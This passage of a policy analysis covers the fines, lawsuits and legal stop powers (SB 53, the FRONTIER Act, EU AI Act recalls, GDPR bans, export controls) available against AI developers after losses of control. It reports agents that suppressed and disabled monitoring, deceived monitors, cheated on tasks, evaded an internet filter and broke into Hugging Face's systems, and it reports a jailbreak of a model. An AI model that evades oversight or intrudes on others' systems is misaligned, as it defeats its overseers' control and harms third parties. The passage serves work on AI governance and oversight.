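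The American state laws mostly penalize failures to provide accurate information. California can fine a developer that makes a false or misleading statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own safety framework. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same breaches. Of these breaches, only failure to comply with the framework can involve poor oversight.

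That route extends to human oversight, because SB 53 requires the framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight mechanisms. But the developer writes the framework and can be fined for breaking it, which gives it a reason to promise little. If OpenAI had promised to halt any test within 30 minutes of a security alert, letting its cyber test continue on 27 June would have been a clear breach. If it had promised only to "respond appropriately", the attorney general would have had to argue that continuing the test was inappropriate. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

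According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber also penalises a developer that skips its annual audit. In that version, the duties to have a framework and an audit do not start until January 2028, so in 2027 Illinois could fine a developer for hiding an incident but would have little basis to fine one for poor oversight.

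Legislators in California and New York originally proposed heavier fines. A bill analysis by the California Legislature records that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million during its passage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

### Fines so far

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine for poor oversight under the AI Act or SB 53. Data protection authorities have been fining companies over automated decisions for several years.

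In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company whose software rated its couriers and could shut some of them out of work, €2.6 million. Among other breaches, the company had no proper procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Foodinho challenged the fine in court. In 2024, the authority fined it another €5 million, again partly over automated decisions, so the earlier fine does not seem to have solved the problem.

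In a German case closer to the decorator's, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 after its software refused credit card applications from people with good credit records. The fine was for failing to explain the refusals properly when the applicants asked, so a company could avoid a similar fine by explaining its refusals better, without letting any employee overrule the software.

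### When a fine deters

In the simplest model of deterrence, a fine works if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of having to pay the fine, *F* is its size and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about 26 minutes at that rate. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million. The actual maximum would have been somewhat lower, because annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the fine is based on turnover for the whole previous year.

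Suppose proper monitoring, trained reviewers and a tested stop control would cost a developer $20 million, and it considers doing without them. This is the expected fine at different chances of having to pay:

| Fine | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 100% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $30 million, or $1 million a day for 30 days | $300,000 | $3 million | $15 million | $30 million |
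| $600 million | $6 million | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |

The $1 million fine never deters this developer, which would still gain $19 million after paying it. The $30 million fine deters it if the chance of having to pay exceeds 67%, and the $600 million fine does so if that chance exceeds about 3%.

A developer may also gain more from skipping safeguards than the safeguards themselves would cost. If they would delay a release, and the delay would cost the developer 5% of one month's revenue, the gain from skipping them is about $83 million. A $600 million fine would deter that only if the developer had at least about a 14% chance of having to pay it. It is hard to know whether any authority achieves that rate for failures inside a laboratory, because outsiders rarely see them.

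Doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect in the formula as doubling its size, so a legislature could hire more inspectors instead of raising the maximum. But if a violation saves $20 million and the fine is capped at $1 million, the saving exceeds the fine even when every violation is caught.

A court or authority may also impose much less than the maximum. But one failure may count as many violations, and SB 53's penalty clause does not specify how to count them. If each of the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents were a separate breach of its framework, SB 53 would allow penalties totaling at least $80 million, or about 35 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

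The formula also depends on somebody weighing the risk and deciding to take it. Knight Capital unintentionally left old code on its eighth server. A fine can still help in such cases if it leads managers to look for faults they don't know about, but this effect is less reliable than the deterrence of deliberate cost-cutting.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large, and engaged in unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and deceptive business practices. Neither claim depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

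Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint describes models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems monitoring them and attack other organisations' computers. It also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. NPR reports that California also accuses OpenAI of poor security practices, stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up.

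The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. NPR reports that the state is also seeking damages. An order to change practices could matter more than the money, because a judge who found a nuisance could require specific safeguards, such as monitoring that agents cannot switch off, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a payment.

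OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals, and said OpenAI would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. Agents from Anthropic and Meta also broke into systems they should not have entered, so his complaint of unfair treatment has some merit. But it is a better reason to investigate those companies too than to leave OpenAI alone.

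The allegations remain unproven, and no ruling had been reported by early December. It is unclear whether the nuisance claim will succeed. California's courts accepted one against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A lawsuit that takes that long might change how companies behave, but it can't replace a power to stop an agent within days.

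The maximum penalty for the unfair competition claim depends on how a court counts violations. California law lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted one misleading statement separately for each of a million Californians who relied on it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

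### The FTC and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The investigation may end without any accusation. Even if the FTC found deception, it generally could not fine a company for a first offence. It would usually obtain an order to stop the practice, and the company would risk a penalty of more than $50,000 for each later violation.

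A day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on the development of advanced AI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. NPR describes it as nonbinding, and it carries no fine or other legal sanction. The White House could not sue a company for breaching it, for example by dismissing its auditor.

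The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. If a company falsely advertises that it follows the accord, the FTC or a state could call the advertising deceptive. Bonta uses the same reasoning when he argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were untrue. The risk of such a claim makes a public promise riskier to break, but it does not help if the promise was vague or nobody can check whether the company kept it.

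### Compensation for injured people

Fines go to the state, so an injured person usually has to sue for compensation. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will make this easier in some cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it was not careless.

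Suppose a hospital buys a new model to sort X-rays by urgency. The model ranks a patient with a collapsed lung last, a tired radiographer accepts the ranking, and the patient suffers lasting injury. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was negligent. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiographer. This partly addresses Elish's worry that operators take the blame for bad designs.

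The patient must still show that the product was defective, but the Directive makes this easier too. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the high-risk rules apply to the hospital's model, the manufacturer could therefore have to pay both a fine and compensation if the design gives the radiographer no real chance to notice and correct a wrong ranking.

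The invoice company cannot claim under the Directive if its agent pays a fraudster, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses do not count. The decorator could not use it against the bank either, because a refused loan causes no injury or property damage. Both would have to rely on contracts, data protection law or national negligence rules. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed AI liability directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove.

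*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules in the United States. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would instead protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. This seems a poor exchange, because victims would bear the cost of ordinary carelessness by a developer that met those conditions.

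### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for federal fines on frontier developers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A developer that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The federal attorney general, or any state attorney general who had chosen to take part, could sue for the fines and ask a court to order compliance. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order to restrict a model, with criminal liability if the violation is willful.

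Daily fines suit a failure of oversight better than a single fixed amount, because such failures tend to last. If a developer ignored its own framework for 100 days and a California court treated this as one violation, SB 53 would allow a fine of $1 million, while the FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day, would allow $100 million. A full year of fines at that rate would be only about 1.8% of $20 billion, so a very profitable breach could remain worthwhile. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day for ordinary breaches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

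The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to avoid a fine by writing an empty framework, because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill omits SB 53's express requirement to manage the risk of models circumventing oversight, which seems odd after Hugging Face. The Under Secretary could probably restore it by regulation.

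The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months. The organisation could refer violations to the federal and participating state attorneys general, which should raise the chance of a fine. A higher maximum fine cannot do that by itself. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. This would be the main risk it faced, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

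Most of the argument about the bill concerns state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. Generally applicable laws would still apply, so California could presumably continue to sue OpenAI for nuisance and unfair competition.

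Supporters want one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praises uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A patchwork does burden developers, who might have to report one incident to several states under different deadlines. But the three state laws are already very similar, and Illinois plans to accept compliance with an equivalent federal law.

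An earlier draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping effect on state laws. The FRONTIER Act's fines would improve on those in all three state laws, but the act would stop the states from correcting their mistakes. For example, California officials are considering a wider reporting duty after the attack on Hugging Face, and under the bill as introduced they would have to wait for Congress.

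In a revised summary of 19 November, Trahan proposed a change that would largely settle this dispute. The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does, creating what she calls "a federal floor". Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

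Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the present Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so a new bill with a federal floor has a better chance than the original text. President Trump could still veto such a bill.

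### Licences, executives and insurance

Losing a licence can cost a developer far more than a fine. OpenAI earns about $55 million a day, based on revenue of $20 billion a year, so a one-day shutdown of its service would cost it about 55 times the maximum fine under SB 53. But neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would create a licence that an authority could revoke. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a large developer from building or running a frontier model without registering, but the fine for doing so is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The comparable charge in the Illinois bill is $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees.

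If lawmakers create a licence, they should allow an authority to withdraw part of it, as California did when it barred Waymo only from freeways. The authority could then, for example, withdraw permission to run cyber tests while a hospital that relies on the developer's model kept using it to sort X-rays.

Shareholders ultimately bear a fine on a company, while the manager who skipped the safeguard may already have collected a bonus, so some prosecutors also sue the manager. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state also seeks damages, surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000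 per violation. The case concerns the safety of a chatbot's users, not agents that escape a test, but a court's view of Altman's responsibility could matter for both.

Personal liability has its own risks. Executives may avoid learning about problems if knowledge makes them liable, or appoint a junior "head of oversight" to take the blame. The company may also pay their fines. British banking rules offer a reasonable model. A bank must name a senior manager for each important area, and regulators can fine that manager personally if the bank breaks a rule in that area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who did not ask what her staff knew would struggle to show that she had taken such steps. At OpenAI, such a rule might have given somebody senior a strong reason to ask about the message board before the tests resumed on 7 July.

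Compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars, would compensate victims even when the company responsible has no money. It could also reward good oversight with lower premiums. Suppose a company's agents have a one in 50 chance each year of causing other people $1 million in losses, which is an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If a tested stop control cuts the chance to one in 200, the expected loss falls to $5,000, and an insurer that checks the control can lower the premium by up to $15,000. That saving gives the company a reason to maintain the control every year, whether or not a regulator visits.

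Compulsory insurance is difficult because insurers know the accident rates of cars but not of AI agents, and some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Many customers may also use agents built on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Without a cap or a government guarantee, an insurer could not safely cover a disaster of the size that SB 53 calls catastrophic. For now, compulsory insurance makes more sense for ordinary harm caused by companies' own agents than for a loss of control at a frontier laboratory.

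### Whether heavy fines discourage disclosure

A serious objection to heavy fines is that they punish honesty. Much of what outsiders know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, and California's complaint draws on the company's disclosures. A competitor that reads the complaint might reasonably conclude that it should investigate less thoroughly, write less down and publish nothing that the law does not require. The public could then learn less about dangerous agents.

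If a company faces a $100 million fine for an incident that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering, it would pay $100 million by reporting the incident but only $10 million on average by staying silent. Raising the fine to $600 million does not remove the incentive to stay silent, because reporting would then cost $600 million and silence an average of $60 million.

But the law can set separate fines for the incident and for hiding it. If a company pays $50 million for an incident it reports promptly and $600 million for one it is caught hiding, a 10% chance of being caught makes hiding cost $60 million on average. Reporting is then cheaper, mainly because of the heavy fine for concealment. The discount for reporting would not be enough alone, since $50 million is still more than the $10 million that hiding would cost on average without the heavier fine.

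The existing rules apply this idea only partly. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach when setting a fine. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for every type of breach, so a developer that hides an incident faces no higher ceiling than one that breaks its framework and reports the result. Either rule would do little to deter a developer from hiding a damaging incident.

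US aviation is more lenient with small errors. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days usually avoids the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Lawmakers could similarly waive fines for AI escapes that are promptly reported and harm nobody. If an escape damages another company, as at Hugging Face, the developer should still pay a reduced fine and full compensation, because that company did not agree to bear the cost of the developer's research.

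## Existing powers to restrict or stop a system

Fines and compensation come after the harm, and it is not obvious who had the legal power to halt OpenAI's agents while they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Authorities in Europe and the United States do have powers to take an AI system out of use. Some of these powers were written for AI, but the best-known stops so far relied on data protection and export law.

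### From evaluation to recall in the EU

The AI Act relies mainly on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that also take unsafe toys and kettles off the market. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out how such an authority can act against an AI system, and the European Commission's *Article 81* covers disputes between countries:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
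| Suspicion | The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| Evaluation | It checks whether the system complies with the AI Act | None |
| Order | If the system does not comply, the company must correct, withdraw or recall it | At most 15 working days to obey |
| Provisional measures | If the company does not act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled | None, but it must notify the Commission and other countries without undue delay |
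| Objections | Other countries' authorities or the Commission can object | Three months, or 30 days for a banned practice |
| Decision | The Commission decides whether a contested measure is justified | Six months from notification, or 60 days for a banned practice |

A withdrawal only prevents further supply of the system. A recall also covers copies that customers already have, and can include disabling them. Switching off an agent that is already running would therefore require a recall.

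If an authority spends four weeks on the evaluation and gives the company the full 15 working days, a national ban comes after about seven weeks. The ban stays in force while member states dispute it. If the Commission finds the ban justified, every other member state must restrict the system too.

Fifteen working days is the maximum, so an authority could give the company as little as one day. EU product rules normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, but if the danger is urgent, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. After a developer reports a serious incident, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. The company can challenge an order in the national courts.

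These powers have few uses for now. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until December 2027, an authority can use Article 79 mainly against banned practices, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, and against breaches of the transparency rules.

The postponement also affects the one power here that doesn't require a breach of the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system to be dangerous must require the company to remove the risk, within a period the authority may set. This would be valuable for agents, because their developers cannot foresee every failure. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to the invoice agent. Article 80 lets an authority challenge a developer's claim that a system on the high-risk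 list is exempt, but it does not let the authority add new uses to the list.

Which authority acts depends on who built the agent. If a developer sells an agent based on its own model, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for supervising it, with exceptions that include law enforcement and some financial uses (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). If another company builds the agent on that model, a national authority supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model. The AI Office has opened a tool for complaints about the systems it supervises (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a withdrawal or recall under the Act, so it is hard to say how long an evaluation takes in practice.

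### The Commission's power over models

The European Commission has had its own power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Most cases would probably end with such commitments.

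The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows such an evaluation after the AI Office has consulted the member states' representatives, for example when a panel of scientists raises an alert. The request for access must give reasons and a deadline. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that draft procedural rules would also require the Commission to specify the technical means of access.

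Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a restriction, withdrawal or recall. The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall immediately in an emergency. A court would still examine whether the request was "necessary and appropriate", and a recall without evidence would be hard to defend.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power as one to require action, although the legal provision uses the word "request". The practical difference depends on the fine for ignoring a request, which is the same as for breaching a provider's other duties and can reach 3% of turnover for a large developer. The provider has a right to be heard and can sue in the EU's courts, but suing does not automatically suspend the measure.

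A fine of that size may not be enough to deter refusal. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $600 million. That is less than two months of its EU revenue, so the developer could save money by refusing a recall that it expected to last longer. The Act has no express daily penalty for continued refusal, though one would be simple to add.

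Article 93 also sets no deadline for the Commission or the provider and has no separate procedure for emergencies. The Commission could therefore act within a day or spend a year in talks. By early December 2026, it appeared not to have publicly used the power.

### When the harm happens during a test

Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text of the AI Act's two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and used purely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

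These exclusions make sense because researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it, and a law that required a model to be safe before anyone could test it would make testing impossible. The broader aim, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

But the exclusions depend on what the developer is doing, not on how much damage results. Suppose a European laboratory tests an unreleased model in a sandbox, and the model escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. The laboratory would probably still be excluded from the Act. An authority could argue that the test had moved into real-world conditions, but the Act's definition seems to describe tests that a developer deliberately runs outside a laboratory. On that reading, the exclusion is hard to justify from the hospital's point of view, because the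 Act would cover a developer that openly tested its model on a real hospital.

Apollo Research, which studies deception and other risks in advanced models, argues that the exclusion ends once a developer uses a system internally for real work, even if no customer ever sees it, because that use puts the system into service. The Act would then cover an unreleased model that writes a European laboratory's software, but not the same model in a hacking test. This reading fits the Act's definition of putting into service, which includes a developer's own use. The Act would apply to an American laboratory only if there were also a link to the EU, such as use of the system's output there.

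The Commission cannot always stop a test, even when the model is on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Article 93 would now let the Commission ask OpenAI to withdraw the model. European customers would lose access, but OpenAI could keep testing it in the United States.

Other laws still apply to a test that goes wrong. Police can investigate a break-in, and a data protection authority can intervene if the agent copies patients' records.

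### Two orders from Italy

On 30 March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It said OpenAI had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train its models, told people too little about this and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored the service on 28 April, after it had provided more information and added an age check and a way to object to the use of data for training.

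The GDPR lets a data protection authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, including a ban. A ban can stop a chatbot completely, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT before finishing its investigation, and OpenAI had to meet the Garante's conditions before it could offer the service in Italy again.

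On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but news reports said that people could still reach the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model. The order did not affect copies running on other people's computers, but this was a minor gap because the Garante was concerned about data going to the two companies.

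The Garante would find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order today. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, so Ireland's authority would normally lead. Another country's authority can still act alone in an emergency, but for no more than three months.

Data protection law also fits some AI harms much better than others. An authority could stop the bank from scoring the decorator if the scoring were unlawful, but it would struggle to find grounds to halt an invoice agent that sends a business's payment to the wrong company.

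### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export law to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, which Anthropic then withdrew for everyone. Lau and colleagues report that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the filters on Fable 5. Senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily before the government turned to export law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify a withdrawal.

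On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

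Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Commerce gave for its order. Congress has authorised interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models could reportedly do. But the order covered every foreign person worldwide, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

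It is less clear whether the law treats remote use of a model as an export. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, she receives only text, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

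Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access to a model might amount to releasing its technology if enough answers can reproduce it, as in distillation, where someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner ready-to-run software as a controlled release, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. The second possible reply, raised by Rozenshtein, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. This argument is stronger, but it supports blocking dangerous answers better than blocking a contract check.

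A control on the model's weights would have a firmer legal basis. It would do little to restrict ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it could cut off access for Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that some of them may be needed to fix the problem.

Outsiders could not settle the factual dispute either, because the government had published no evidence against which to check the two sides' accounts. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon to operate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

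Lau and colleagues report that officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that, according to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider.

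No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. This could easily happen again, because a short shutdown may end before a judge can examine it.

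Commerce's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). He said the government had assessed the risk itself. Members of both parties questioned the agency's approach, and the senior Democrat on the committee objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that such letters leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* objects that strict controls encourage customers to buy from other countries.

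The order's main strength was speed, since Anthropic disabled both models within hours. But it was badly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, an American criminal with the same jailbreak would have kept his access. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments and wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. That request is hard to dispute, even though Anthropic lost money because of the order.

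The worry about arbitrary use has a precedent. In February and March 2026, the US government labelled Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The ruling did not concern the export controls. It came six months after the first measures, a long time for a company to wait if a government misuses a stop power.

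### Courts and emergency statutes

A court can order a company to stop even where no regulator can. In an urgent case, a US federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, sometimes before hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. A company that disobeys is in contempt, and the judge can impose fines that grow every day until it complies, which is a stronger threat than the single fine behind Article 93.

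But the plaintiff must have a legal claim and know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. The federal computer crime statute lets victims seek an injunction, but it mostly covers intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. The FTC can ask a court to halt unfair or deceptive practices while it pursues a case. State attorneys general can allege a public nuisance, as California does in its suit against OpenAI. A judge might well be reluctant to halt a laboratory's work on such a theory before anyone has tested it at trial.

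People also cite several emergency statutes, none of which Congress designed for this purpose:

| Statute | What it allows | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The government can put its own orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence | Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to halt production |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | In a declared emergency, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad, and there is an exemption for "informational materials" |
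| Communications Act, section 706 | The president can close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or threat of war | Its drafters had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and its reach over data centres is untested |

In February 2026, according to the court order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. He was trying to obtain more AI rather than restrict it. A lawyer might argue, on a creative reading of the Act, that the government could also allocate a dangerous model's computing capacity to somebody else, but it would be unwise to rely on a court accepting that argument in an emergency.

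The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks like a stronger basis for acting against a Chinese service than against an American laboratory. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Anthropic. Cutting off the electricity would not avoid these legal problems, because Colgan and colleagues at Brown University found no lawful way for US officials to do that quickly.

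### Britain and Australia

Neither Britain nor Australia has a general power to switch off an AI system. Britain's data protection regulator can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, and in urgent cases the order can take effect after 24 hours. This is roughly the power that Italy used, with the same limits. Ministers could also make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an emergency threatened serious damage, such as loss of life or disruption of essential services. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. They could presumably apply to a data centre in Britain, but ministers have never used the Act's emergency powers.

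Australian consumer law treats software as goods, and a minister can ban consumer goods for 60 days, extendable to 120, if they may injure someone. An agent that gave dangerous medical advice might meet that test, but one that only read health insurance records probably would not. The government can also direct operators of critical infrastructure during a serious cyberattack, as a last resort. When an agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, the government could have closed the portal if it had known. It would have needed the developer's cooperation, or another country's help, to stop an agent that was running abroad.

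### When companies stop by themselves

In 2026, most of the stops that followed a loss of control were the companies' own decisions. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

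No authority is known to have ordered any of these pauses, but calling them voluntary needs some qualification because both companies knew what had happened in June. Lau and colleagues report that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed although it had planned otherwise. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

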